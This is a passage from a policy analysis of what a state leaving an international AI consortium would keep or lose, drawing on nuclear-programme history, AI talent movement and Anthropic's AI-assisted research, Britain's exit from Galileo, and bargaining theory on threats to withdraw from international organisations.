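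*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, is closer to the case of a consortium because it examines technical assistance from a joint body, the IAEA. They found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the production and processing of reactor fuel. Seeking weapons does not mean obtaining them, however, and Alexander Montgomery argues in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that foreign assistance has sometimes slowed weapons programmes because the recipients struggled to absorb it.

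All of these studies include very few successes, so reclassifying two or three can change a result. None of them separates the effect of returning staff from that of documents and equipment, so they cannot provide the missing number in the formula either. Based on these studies, it is fairly likely that direct help with the hardest parts of a programme matters, but uncertain how much general training does.

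### How many people hold the know-how in AI

Nobody has published a count of the people who could lead the training of a frontier AI model, but author lists give a rough idea of team size. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 31 authors, and DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 had almost 200. Most people on a list of 200 know one part of the work well, such as preparing data or keeping thousands of chips running together. Presumably far fewer understand how the parts fit. A state may need more people than the list names to repeat the work, because the list leaves out many of those who built the data centres and basic software.

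Some small groups have left AI companies and rebuilt much of what they had worked on there. Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and their company released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023 and released a capable small model that September. Neither group could lawfully take its former employers' weights or code, but both knew which methods worked.

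These founders could also raise money, rent chips from cloud companies and hire freely, which a departing member under export controls could not count on. Former OpenAI and Google researchers founded Adept in 2022 with similar expertise, but the company gave up developing its own general models, partly because of the fundraising this would have required. Amazon hired much of its team in 2024. The AI cases have the same bias as the nuclear ones, because Anthropic is better known than Adept.

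Staff often move between the large laboratories, but the flow is uneven. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) from SignalFire, a venture-capital company, found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. These moves are probably one reason the leading companies stay within months of each other. If a consortium banned large training runs elsewhere, its staff would have no competing laboratory to join, and a member that left would be the first other place where they could use what they knew.

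### What trade-secret cases show

Recent court cases mostly concern copied files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while preparing to run his own company in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026, more than three and a half years after he began copying files.

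In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok model before taking a job at OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI the following month. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the suit against OpenAI because xAI had to allege facts showing that OpenAI itself had obtained or used the secrets, not just that it had hired several xAI employees.

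Unlike copying files, remembering that a certain method failed leaves no record that a court can examine. Most of the leading American laboratories are based in California, where a company cannot stop an engineer from taking a new job by arguing that the engineer would inevitably use its secrets in that job. Courts there also refuse to enforce most non-compete clauses. English courts will enforce reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used clauses of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain.

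### How far the law reaches a state's own nationals

A company can at least sue a former employee in a court that both sides have to obey. The contracts and criminal penalties in the MAGIC plan would be weaker, because a scientist who had gone home would be under the departing member's jurisdiction. That member's government could release its citizens from their promises or order them to break those promises.

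Khan's case shows how little another country's courts can do. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Khan was running Pakistan's enrichment laboratory throughout, and the Netherlands could have enforced a sentence only if Pakistan had handed him over. Many countries, including France, do not extradite their own citizens.

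The McMahon Act was far stricter, but it mainly constrained people within reach of American courts. It stopped Penney's former colleagues from telling him anything new, but he could still use what he had learned in New Mexico to design a bomb in Kent.

Individuals would still face some pressure to keep their promises. A scientist who had savings abroad, or who hoped to work in another member state later, would have reason to do so even if the government at home did not care. But the scientists a government most wanted for its own programme would also be the ones it could most easily compensate for any losses.

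A cooling-off period is meant to make knowledge less useful by delaying its use. The United States in effect imposed one on Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. After accusing Qian of communist sympathies, American officials kept him in the country from 1950 to 1955, partly so that what he knew would go out of date. They then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966. Qian could still organise and teach rocket engineers after the five-year delay, even though his knowledge of particular American projects may well have become outdated.

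A researcher would probably lose more current knowledge in a year away from frontier AI than in a year away from rocketry in the 1950s. But that year would protect the consortium only while the researcher stayed out of the departing member's laboratories, which the consortium could not enforce inside another country. It could impose the delay before people went home, for example by moving staff to less sensitive work for their last year. This would not help if a government recalled its citizens without warning, as the Soviet government did in 1960.

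### CERN's break with Russia

CERN ended its co-operation agreement with Russia on 30 November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Russia was never a member, but its institutes had helped to build the laboratory's main accelerator and detectors. About 500 scientists who worked for Russian institutes lost their access to CERN. CERN's governing council announced the decision almost a year in advance, which gave other teams time to take over the Russians' tasks.

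The rule applied to employers, not nationality. A Russian physicist at a German or French university could keep working at CERN, and some scientists left their Russian institutes to stay there. CERN also kept its separate agreement with the joint institute at Dubna, so part of the connection survived.

CERN had little reason to fear what the departing scientists knew, because it publishes its results. An AI consortium could use the same distinction between researchers and their governments for a different purpose, to keep skills from leaving, by offering individual researchers the chance to stay in their posts when their government left. The remaining members would then have to trust people whose families and former employers were in the departing state, and the example of Fuchs suggests that some security services would refuse.

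### When AI systems do part of the research

The lessons of the nuclear cases depend on people doing the skilled work, which is becoming less true in AI. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), an article on Anthropic's October securities filing, reports that the company's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

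As of August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and took part in more than 90% of it, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

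The 26% estimate has an obvious weakness. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how far AI had taken over each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. METR, an independent group, has since looked at the results of the work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an eleven-week investigation in which the researchers saw internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the main finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The researchers tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

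The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks that even a written description of some of its methods would help a competitor.

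Staff who mostly supervise an AI system get less practice in doing the work themselves, and the system stays behind when they leave. They might have learned little, like the board-game players who did well with AI help and then lost most of their advantage without it. But a small group that goes home with good judgement could hand much of the routine work to an AI system there, and would need fewer colleagues than Penney did.

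The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a departing member has 25 engineers, and that rebuilding the training methods takes 900 person-months of routine work and 300 of work that needs judgement. AI tools make the routine work five times faster but do not help with judgement. Engineers who only supervised the consortium's AI take twice as long on the work that needs judgement.

| Engineers' experience | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
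|---|---|---|
| They did the work themselves | 48 months | 19 months |
| They mostly supervised AI | 60 months | 31 months |

In this example, the tools at home matter more than the engineers' experience. If the proportions were reversed, with 300 person-months of routine work and 900 that needed judgement, experience would matter more. With AI tools, experienced engineers would need 38 months and engineers who had only supervised would need 74.

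The departing member could use open-weight models as tools, though perhaps only old ones after a training ban. It would also have far fewer chips to run them on than Anthropic has for its 30,000 agents.

Even very fast engineers would have to wait for experiments and training runs, and experts disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic has estimated that its staff's productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double its overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this, and guesses that progress would double if research labour became about five times faster. If Redwood's guess is right, a departing member with good AI tools could rebuild much sooner than the history of human research teams suggests.

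Faster progress would also make the staff's knowledge go out of date sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defines as twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. If a consortium's laboratory moved at that speed, researchers away for one year would miss as much progress as they would once have missed in two. The same cooling-off period would then give more protection, at least for knowledge of particular methods.

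Judgement may not remain exclusive to human researchers either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If the trend continues, a consortium would learn more about what a departing member could rebuild from knowing which AI models its returning scientists could run than from a list of those scientists.

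## What a departing member loses, as shown by the United Kingdom and Galileo

A departing member would keep its engineers and its archive but lose access to the shared advisor. Knowledge can stay useful without further help from its supplier, but a live service has to be continually provided. The United Kingdom experienced this difference when it left the European Union and lost its part in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. British companies had built important parts of the satellites and still knew how to build them. But Britain lost its right to Galileo's encrypted signal, and by December 2026 it had not built a replacement.

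### How Galileo works

Each Galileo satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The signal travels at the speed of light, so a receiver can calculate how far away the satellite is:

distance = speed of light × (time received − time sent)

A receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position in three dimensions and correct its own cheap clock. An error of a millionth of a second in a satellite's clock would make the measured distance wrong by 300 metres. Ground controllers therefore continually measure the satellites' clocks and orbits and send up corrections. The orbit data that a satellite broadcasts are usable for about four hours. A navy that had recorded every Galileo signal for ten years would know where its ships had been, but it could not use the recordings to locate a ship the next day.

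Galileo has offered initial services since 2016 (Mitchell, 2026, *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services*). Anyone with a suitable receiver can use its open signal for free, and most recent smartphones combine it with the American Global Positioning System (GPS). Galileo also has an encrypted signal for governments, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), whose users include armed forces and emergency services. The PRS is harder to jam (drown out with noise) and harder to spoof (imitate with a false signal that receivers mistake for the real one).

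A receiver can use the PRS only if it has current encryption keys. The EU's space agency, EUSPA, manages access from security centres in France and Spain, and each participating country has an authority that oversees its own users. The EU can cut off a country by refusing to issue new keys, without changing anything on the satellites.

A 2011 EU decision sets the rules for access to the PRS. Member states and the main EU institutions may use the PRS by right. Any other country needs two agreements with the EU, one on protecting classified information and one on the terms of access. The second may let the country's companies make receivers, but not the security modules inside them. Michel Barnier, the EU's chief negotiator, pointed out in 2018 that Britain had helped make these rules as a member. The House of Commons' European Scrutiny Committee also concluded that the EU could exclude Britain,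 according to European Sources Online's *UK can be excluded from Galileo Public Regulated Service*. The founders of a consortium might write its rules for outsiders more carefully if they remembered that the rules could one day apply to them.

### Exclusion before the exit

Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave the EU, with the exit due two years later. By the government's figures, Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, although British companies had earned part of this back through contracts. Surrey Satellite Technology, in Guildford, supplied 22 navigation payloads, the equipment that generates a satellite's signals, according to SatNews (2020). The British arm of the software company CGI worked on the security of the Public Regulated Service (PRS), Galileo's encrypted service for government users, and Airbus developed much of the ground control system in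 Portsmouth.

The EU began moving secure work out of Britain more than a year before the planned exit. In January 2018 the European Commission decided to transfer a backup security centre from Hampshire to Spain. It also told the British government that British companies could not take on new secure contracts, because these would give a future non-member sensitive knowledge of Galileo. In May an Airbus executive told a Commons committee that the company would have to move the work to France and Germany if it won the next ground control contract. Britain was still paying into the EU budget when it lost access to new secure contracts.

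Barnier said Britain could still negotiate access to the PRS as a non-member. The British government also wanted British companies to keep working on the secure parts of the project, and it wanted enough technical information to judge whether its armed forces could depend on the signal. In a technical note of May 2018, it said it could not accept the EU's decision to block British manufacturers and to keep the government out of those parts.

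The note also warned that excluding British companies could delay Galileo by up to three years and cost the EU up to €1 billion more, and that if Britain lost access, the two sides would have to discuss the money it had already paid. Ministers told British companies that they would need official permission before doing further work on the PRS, which could have stopped CGI from transferring its expertise to the continent. In June, the European Space Agency, which buys the satellites for the EU, prepared to open the next round of contracts. Britain objected, but the other members went ahead.

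None of these moves got Britain what it wanted. The withdrawal agreement did not refund its contribution, and companies elsewhere in Europe took over the secure work. At the end of November 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May announced that British forces and critical infrastructure would not rely on the PRS.

Britain chose not to become a paying customer because it did not want to depend on a secure signal that it could neither inspect nor influence. A state that left an AI consortium could face a similar choice. Forethought's plan could let it buy access to some models, but it would no longer have its own people in the laboratory to check that nobody had altered them. It might therefore use the models for medical advice but not for questions about its defences.

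### The plan for a British system

In August 2018 the government announced an eighteen-month, £92 million study to design a national satellite navigation system. Estimates of the complete system's cost ranged from £3 billion to £5 billion. The government closed the programme in September 2020, after spending a little over £60 million, and said it would look for newer and cheaper alternatives.

British engineers knew a great deal about payloads, encryption and ground control, but no country had built Galileo alone. The satellites' atomic clocks came from Switzerland and Italy, and French and Russian rockets launched them. A system with worldwide coverage needs about 24 working satellites, which wear out after a decade or two. To keep its own system running, the British government would have had to buy satellites and pay controllers indefinitely.

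Britain also already had a good alternative in GPS. Annett, who argued for a British system in Inside GNSS's *The rocky road to a UK GNSS*, saw no reason to think the United States would ever deny Britain access to GPS, but warned that somebody else might jam it or remove its signal in some other way. This is a rather weak argument for building more satellites, because all satellite navigation signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, and a jammer that blocks GPS can often block neighbouring signals too. A British encrypted signal would have been harder to fake, but British forces could already use the encrypted GPS signal.

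### OneWeb

In July 2020, two months before it closed the programme, the government agreed to invest $500 million in OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite internet company. The Indian company Bharti Global invested the same amount. Some supporters of the purchase hoped that OneWeb's satellites could also provide navigation.

There were good reasons to doubt that OneWeb could be an alternative to Galileo. OneWeb had designed its satellites for broadband, without the very accurate atomic clocks that navigation satellites carry. They orbit at about 1,200 kilometres, against roughly 23,000 for Galileo's. A lower satellite can deliver a stronger signal, but it covers a smaller part of the Earth, so a navigation service needs many more of them. The Commons Science and Technology Committee was wary of OneWeb as an alternative, according to FLYER's *UK stance on satellite positioning criticised*. The business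 department's most senior official would not authorise the purchase as good value for money, and required a written order from the minister.

OneWeb merged with the French satellite operator Eutelsat in 2023, and Britain kept a minority stake. The purchase gave Britain an interest in a working communications network but no substitute for the PRS. In October 2022 the Commons Defence Committee called the government's approach to developing its own navigation capability "woeful", as Savage reports in *Defence Committee calls UK 'third-rank space power'*.

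### The service that pilots lost

British pilots noticed the loss of another EU service much sooner. The European Geostationary Navigation Overlay Service (EGNOS) corrects GPS signals and warns users within seconds if they become unreliable. Small airports could use it to guide aircraft towards the runway in poor visibility without installing expensive radio equipment. Britain lost this use of EGNOS in June 2021.

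Receivers in Britain can still pick up signals from the EGNOS satellites. But British airports no longer have an agreement that makes the provider responsible for the signal's safety, so aircraft may not rely on it for these landings. In March 2026 a transport minister told the Commons that the government was still studying the practicalities, costs and benefits of rejoining, according to Westminster Brief's *European Geostationary Navigation Overlay Service* (2026).

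A state that left a consortium could be in a similar position even if it kept a working copy of an old model. The model would still produce answers, but nobody would warn the state when other users discovered a dangerous fault. Hospitals and air traffic controllers might have to stop using the model for some tasks on the day the warnings ended, even if it still worked well.

### British policy in 2026

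The UK Government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026), published in September, provides more than £7.8 billion for space up to the financial year 2029/30. Its approach to navigation is to use several independent systems that do not all fail for the same reason. RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), from an American foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, reprints the relevant chapter. ("PNT" stands for positioning, navigation and timing.) Most of the money in the chapter's main investments goes to technology on the ground or to research:

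| Investment | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Timing Centre | £248 million | To supply accurate time without satellites |
| Quantum technology | £205 million | To research new kinds of navigation and sensing |
| eLoran | £71 million | To broadcast navigation signals from transmitters on land |
| European Space Agency programmes | £59 million | To develop navigation technology and help British companies sell it |

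These total £583 million, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for a British satellite system. They would not provide the same service, since eLoran covers only a region and is less precise than satellite navigation. But its low-frequency signals are far stronger at the receiver than a satellite's, which makes them difficult to jam.

Britain's earlier eLoran service also depended on its neighbours. From 2014, ships near several British ports could use it to find their position, but their receivers needed signals from transmitters in other countries as well as the one in Cumbria. When France and Norway switched theirs off at the end of 2015, the positioning service ended, though the Cumbrian transmitter could still supply the time. Britain lost the service even though its engineers understood eLoran well and the country had not withdrawn from anything.

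The government has not chosen a final design for its backups. By 2030 it wants to have finished studies of a system that would combine eLoran with satellites. In November 2026 it asked companies about timing and positioning equipment that would work when satellite navigation was unreliable, according to RNTF's *RFI* (2026).

### The encrypted service and other non-members

Britain has so far lost less from its exclusion than it might seem, because the PRS is late. In 2020 SatNews reported that the EU expected it to be fully operational in 2026. In July 2026, according to Mitchell, it was still approaching initial operating capability, the earlier stage at which users can begin to rely on a service. That month EUSPA reorganised its staff to support secure services around the clock. The gap between Britain and the members will grow once their forces can use the PRS routinely.

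The University of Leicester's *UK EU space cooperation for European strategic autonomy* presents Norway as a model of how a country outside the EU can get Galileo's encrypted signal by accepting security rules and contributing money. Canada signed space agreements with the EU on 30 October 2026, but accounts of them conflict. A Tech Times article reprinted in RNTF's *Canada Opens Formal Talks on Galileo Access as Arctic GPS Accuracy Degrades* (2026) reports that they opened negotiations on access to the encrypted signal. A Canadian source whom RNTF calls authoritative denies this and describes a collaboration on precise measurement and Galileo's operation. Canada is therefore not yet an example of a non-member obtaining the signal.

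Britain has not ruled out rejoining Galileo. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that the government would consider EU programmes case by case, according to Parallel Parliament's *Galileo System* (2025). The minister added that the public could still use Galileo's open signal and that the armed forces had the secure GPS service.

Britain and the EU held a summit in Brussels on 20 November 2026 and concluded agreements on food standards, emissions trading and a scheme for young people. The House of Commons Library's *UK–EU summit agreements 2026* (2026) shows that none of the three concerns satellite navigation. The first seventeen points of the Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) include a general commitment to co-operate on security and defence but do not mention Galileo.

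Britain has, however, rejoined Copernicus, the EU's programme for observing the Earth from space. Copernicus gives most of its data away, so readmitting Britain raised fewer concerns about secrecy. The contrast with Galileo suggests that a state that left a consortium might rejoin its medical research more easily than the laboratory that trained the advisor.

### Why Britain did not rebuild the service

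The space strategy estimates that losing all satellite navigation would cost Britain £1.4 billion in a day and £7.64 billion in a week. A week's outage would therefore cost more than the highest estimate for building a national system, which is £5 billion.

But leaving Galileo did not cause an outage, since GPS and Galileo's open signal kept working. A British system would have been worth only what it added to them:

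added value = value with a British system − value with the existing ones

Suppose that each year there was a 1% chance, an invented figure, of a week in which GPS and Galileo both failed but a British system kept working. The British system would save an average of about £76 million a year, or £1.1 billion over fifteen years. Even if British expertise had cut construction costs from £4 billion to £3 billion, the system would still have cost far more than it saved. This calculation leaves out the system's military value, which is harder to price, but the secure GPS signal reduced that value too.

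Although Britain's retained knowledge made a new system cheaper, the country needed one much less because it had GPS. That is probably the main reason the government closed the programme in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, although very high public borrowing at the time may also have mattered.

Other governments have built navigation systems even though GPS was free. The EU began Galileo largely because its members did not want to depend on a system the American military could switch off. India built a regional system, and Indian accounts often trace the decision to an American refusal to provide GPS data during the 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan. A fallback is much less useful to a government that does not trust the country controlling it. Britain trusted the United States enough to rely on GPS, but many states that might leave an AI consortium would not have so close an ally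 with a comparable system.

### Whether a departing member would have a GPS

A departing member's alternatives would depend largely on the consortium's design. A member that left the Oxford partnership of bridge powers could still buy access to American or Chinese models. It would again depend on the foreign suppliers that the partnership was supposed to help it avoid, but its hospitals and ministries would at least have a capable system. Under Forethought's plan, the strongest American models would belong to the project the state had left, so the state would need the project's permission to buy access or would have to look for a supplier outside it. Under MAGIC, a departing member would have even fewer alternatives, because no other institution could lawfully develop advanced AI.

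An AI service also gives its supplier more power than GPS gives the United States. GPS receivers do not transmit to the satellites, so the American government does not learn who is using the open signal or where they are. A state that queried a foreign AI model would reveal its concerns to the supplier, and the supplier could refuse to answer that state while continuing to serve everyone else. The state could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own chips, but that model would probably be weaker than the advisor. This weakness would matter most in dealings with states that still had the advisor.

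### What lasting answers change

A member that left the consortium would still have the shared advisor's past answers, whereas Britain had no such answers from Galileo after it left. These answers might affect a government's decision about whether to build its own system, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that the advisor is worth £10 billion a year to a member. After the member leaves, its archive is worth £4 billion in the first year, and half as much each year after that as the answers go out of date. An outside AI service, if one is available, adds another £5 billion a year. The annual loss is what remains:

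loss = value of the advisor − value of the archive − value of the outside service

| Year after leaving | Value of the archive | Loss with an outside service | Loss without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4 billion | £1 billion | £6 billion |
| 2 | £2 billion | £3 billion | £8 billion |
| 3 | £1 billion | £4 billion | £9 billion |
| 4 | £0.5 billion | £4.5 billion | £9.5 billion |

If a national system as good as the advisor would cost £7 billion a year, a state with the outside service would never find it worth building, because its loss would never exceed £5 billion. A state without the service would have good reason to build one, because it would lose more than £7 billion from the second year onwards. In this example, the archive reduces the loss from leaving at first but does not change whether the state eventually wants its own system.

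The archive could also make the new system cheaper, because the advisor's answers could include methods for building AI. Galileo's users could not learn how to build a satellite from its navigation signal. If these methods reduced the new system's annual cost from £7 billion to £4.2 billion, even the state with an outside service would have reason to build from the fourth year. The British case may therefore understate how often a state leaving an AI consortium would try to replace what it had lost.

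The example treats the values as certain and ignores the years needed for construction. It also assumes that the state can do without the advisor while it builds a replacement. Britain had that time because leaving Galileo did not disrupt its banks, ports or telephone networks. A government that relied on the advisor's daily plans for its power grid would need a replacement the day after it left.

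The remaining members might prefer to limit what a former member loses, because cutting it off from every capable AI system would give it the strongest reason to build a rival. They could weaken that reason by selling it a less capable service, much as the free GPS signal helped persuade Britain that it did not need its own satellites. Whether the former member accepted would depend on how far it trusted them not to withdraw the service in the next dispute.

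## The threat to leave as bargaining leverage

What a state would lose by leaving also affects what it can demand while it stays. If a member asks for lower dues or more of the shared advisor's time, the others have more reason to agree when they believe that it could manage alone and that they would be worse off without it. The member may get what it wants without giving notice of withdrawal.

### Exit and voice

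In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving (exit) or by staying and pressing for change (voice). Shoppers mostly use exit, while members of a political party are more likely to complain first. Hirschman thought the possibility of exit makes voice more effective, because leaders listen more carefully to someone who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most may leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

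*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) applies the idea to states. A government's voice includes debating, voting and making backroom deals. When these fail, it may threaten to leave, hoping that the other members would rather change the rules than lose it.

In Forethought's project, the United States could outvote the other eight founders on most questions and would seldom need to threaten anything. Those eight would each hold about 2% of the votes, so they could usually only argue or threaten to leave.

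### What makes a threat credible

A bargainer can always announce that an offer is final. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that the other side can dismiss this as "mere bombast" unless the bargainer would be better off carrying out the threat. A state's threat to leave is therefore credible only if the state can leave and would prefer leaving to accepting the terms on offer.

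The other members must also stand to lose something if one leaves, or they will let it go. Britain's countermoves over Galileo failed largely because companies elsewhere in Europe could take over the secure work.

A government can make a threat more believable by making it harder to back down. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a government that makes public promises before trade talks so that voters would punish it for conceding much. The tactic is risky because two governments that make incompatible promises may fail to reach an agreement that both would have preferred to having none.

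### Splitting the gain equally

A party's outside option is what it would get if it left the negotiation or the consortium. Muthoo's example is a woman who is negotiating to sell her house to one buyer and has a fixed offer from another. If she accepts the fixed offer, her talks with the first buyer end.

A simple way to predict a bargain is to give each side its outside option and split the remaining gain equally. Suppose that a consortium is worth 100 a year with member M in it. Without M, the rest would get 70, and M alone would get 5. These numbers are invented. Staying together produces 100 − 70 − 5 = 25 more than separating, so M gets 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 and the rest get 82.5. As a formula:

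M's share = (total value + M's value alone − the others' value without M) / 2

Now suppose that M has collected several years of answers from the advisor, which raise the value it could produce alone to 15. Its share becomes (100 + 15 − 70) / 2 = 22.5. M contributes no more than before, but its share has risen by 5 because it could now do better without the others.

### When an outside option changes nothing

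A strong objection to this calculation is that the others can ignore M's threat. Suppose M demands 22.5 and threatens to leave for 15, and the others refuse to go above 17.5. If M left, it would give up 17.5 to get 15, and the others know this.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) provided the theory behind this objection in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. On this view, an outside option only sets a minimum on what M gets. It has no effect unless it exceeds what M would get anyway, and then the others have to match it but need not offer more.

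| M's value if it leaves | M's share if the gain is split equally | M's share if the outside option is only a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 25 | 27.5 | 25 |

Both methods give M 30 when M could get 30 alone. If M could get more than 30 alone, M and the others would get more in total by separating, so no bargain could keep them together.

The two methods make different assumptions about what happens while the parties disagree. In one of the 1986 paper's two models, the parties want to settle because they lose by delay. The bargain therefore starts from what each side has during the deadlock. In the example, M would get 5 and the others 70 while the dispute lasted, and M could get 15 only by leaving for good. Its share would stay at 17.5.

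In the other model, the parties want to settle because the talks might collapse at any moment for reasons outside their control, such as an election or a spying scandal. If the talks collapsed, M would be out with its 15, whether or not it had meant to leave. That 15 is therefore part of the starting point for bargaining, and M gets 22.5. A real dispute would involve both delay and some risk of collapse, so M's share would probably fall between the two models' results.

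*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the first model in a laboratory. The model predicts that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise leave to take it, and this did well against the equal-split prediction. But laboratory bargainers face little risk that an election will end the talks, so the result does not settle which model fits governments better.

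### An archive is useful before a state leaves

A consortium member can use its old answers during a dispute without leaving. Muthoo calls what a party has while a disagreement lasts its inside option. A house seller's inside option is the comfort of living in the house until she sells it. Another buyer's offer is not an inside option, because she cannot accept it and keep negotiating with the first buyer. Inside options are part of the starting point for bargaining even when delay is the only harm from disagreement.

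M would still have to leave before it could use the archive for some purposes. It could consult old medical answers at once, but a ban on large training runs would stop it from using the archive to train a rival system. Suppose that of the 10 the archive adds to the value M can get on its own, 4 is available during the dispute and 6 only after M leaves. M's starting point is then 9, and its share is (100 + 9 − 70) / 2 = 19.5, even with no risk that the talks will collapse.

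The archive would also make M more patient. Muthoo notes that a trade union with a large strike fund or a company with full warehouses gets a better deal because it can hold out for longer. British governments knew this and built up a year's stock of coal before the 1984 miners' strike. A state with a large archive could similarly hold out if the consortium stopped answering it, unless the state depended on the advisor's daily plans.

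### Limits of the theory

The example treats all the other members as one party. According to Binmore and colleagues' survey, the models no longer predict a single outcome once there are three bargainers. If the bargainers are patient enough, any division can be stable, depending on what each expects the others to do. A consortium of nine governments could therefore settle on many different terms, and past practice or a persuasive chair might matter more than anyone's outside option.

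Whether a threat to leave is credible also depends on when a party is allowed to leave. In the standard model, it can leave only after hearing a last offer from the other side. If it can instead leave as soon as its own offer is refused, the other side takes the threat seriously in only some equilibria. A notice period guarantees time for a last offer, which makes it easier for the other members to wait and see whether the state means to leave. It also gives the state time to change its mind.

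### How often states carry out their threats

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), a policy brief by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, counts 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. States later returned in about half of the cases. The researchers found no long-term increase in withdrawals.

States carry out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw. A state that stays may have won what it wanted or may never have meant to leave, so the figure doesn't show how many threats were bluffs. The brief gives no rate for how often threats win concessions and describes the conditions for success only as complicated.

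Threats to leave the International Whaling Commission have had different outcomes. In 1959, several members threatened to leave in a dispute over quotas. When the commission adjusted its policies, Britain and Japan withdrew their threats, but the Netherlands left anyway. It returned in 1962 after reforms, left again in 1970 and came back in 1977. Japan announced in 2018 that it would leave, after years of failing to overturn a ban on commercial whaling.

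It is often hard to tell what a threat to leave achieved. After President Trump threatened in 2018 to leave NATO, other members moved faster towards spending 2% of their national income on defence. But they had already promised to do this in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, and had good reasons of their own.

Leaving also has disadvantages. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that political-risk firms are more likely to downgrade countries that have left an organisation, and that other states are less likely to sign treaties with them. These averages cover bodies as minor as a timber organisation, so they are probably a poor guide to what a member would lose by giving up access to a superhuman advisor.

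How much a withdrawal harms the remaining members depends on who leaves. In an earlier paper, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, the same researchers found that one in six withdrawals was followed by the end of the organisation, though they doubted that a single departure would usually cause it. Losing a founding member is more dangerous. One exit seldom leads to others, but after Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left within five years. If a state's threat to leave an AI consortium made other members consider leaving too, that state would have more leverage than its own contribution would give it.

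### The United States and the Universal Postal Union

The clearest case of a successful threat to leave involved the Universal Postal Union, which sets what post offices pay each other to deliver foreign mail. A 1969 formula gave developing countries low rates, and China still benefited from it 50 years later. The White House estimated that this cost the United States up to $500 million a year. The Obama administration had obtained a 20% increase in rates in 2016, but the imbalance remained.

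In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, but said it would stay if the members fixed the rates it was paid for delivering mail from abroad. The members called an emergency congress for September 2019, just before the exit was due. The United States said it would accept either of two proposals. The members voted 78 to 57 against the more radical one, which would have let every country set its own rates immediately. They then unanimously adopted a compromise that let countries importing more than 75,000 tonnes of mail a year set their own rates from July 2020. The United States withdrew its notice.

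The threat was credible because leaving was lawful and the administration was already preparing to do it. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Successes & Messes*, the alternative was a "postal Brexit" in the holiday season, in which the United States would try to negotiate separate agreements with the rest of the world. That would have been unpleasant both for Americans and for everyone who sent them parcels. The United States handled about half of the world's mail, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet that supported the campaign.

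Other things also helped the United States get new terms. The 57 votes for the radical proposal suggest many members already wanted change. The United States also named terms it would accept, and countries that set their own rates agreed to help pay for the union's pensions and security. The same administration gave notice to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, and a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles. Neither notice led to new terms, and the United States left both.

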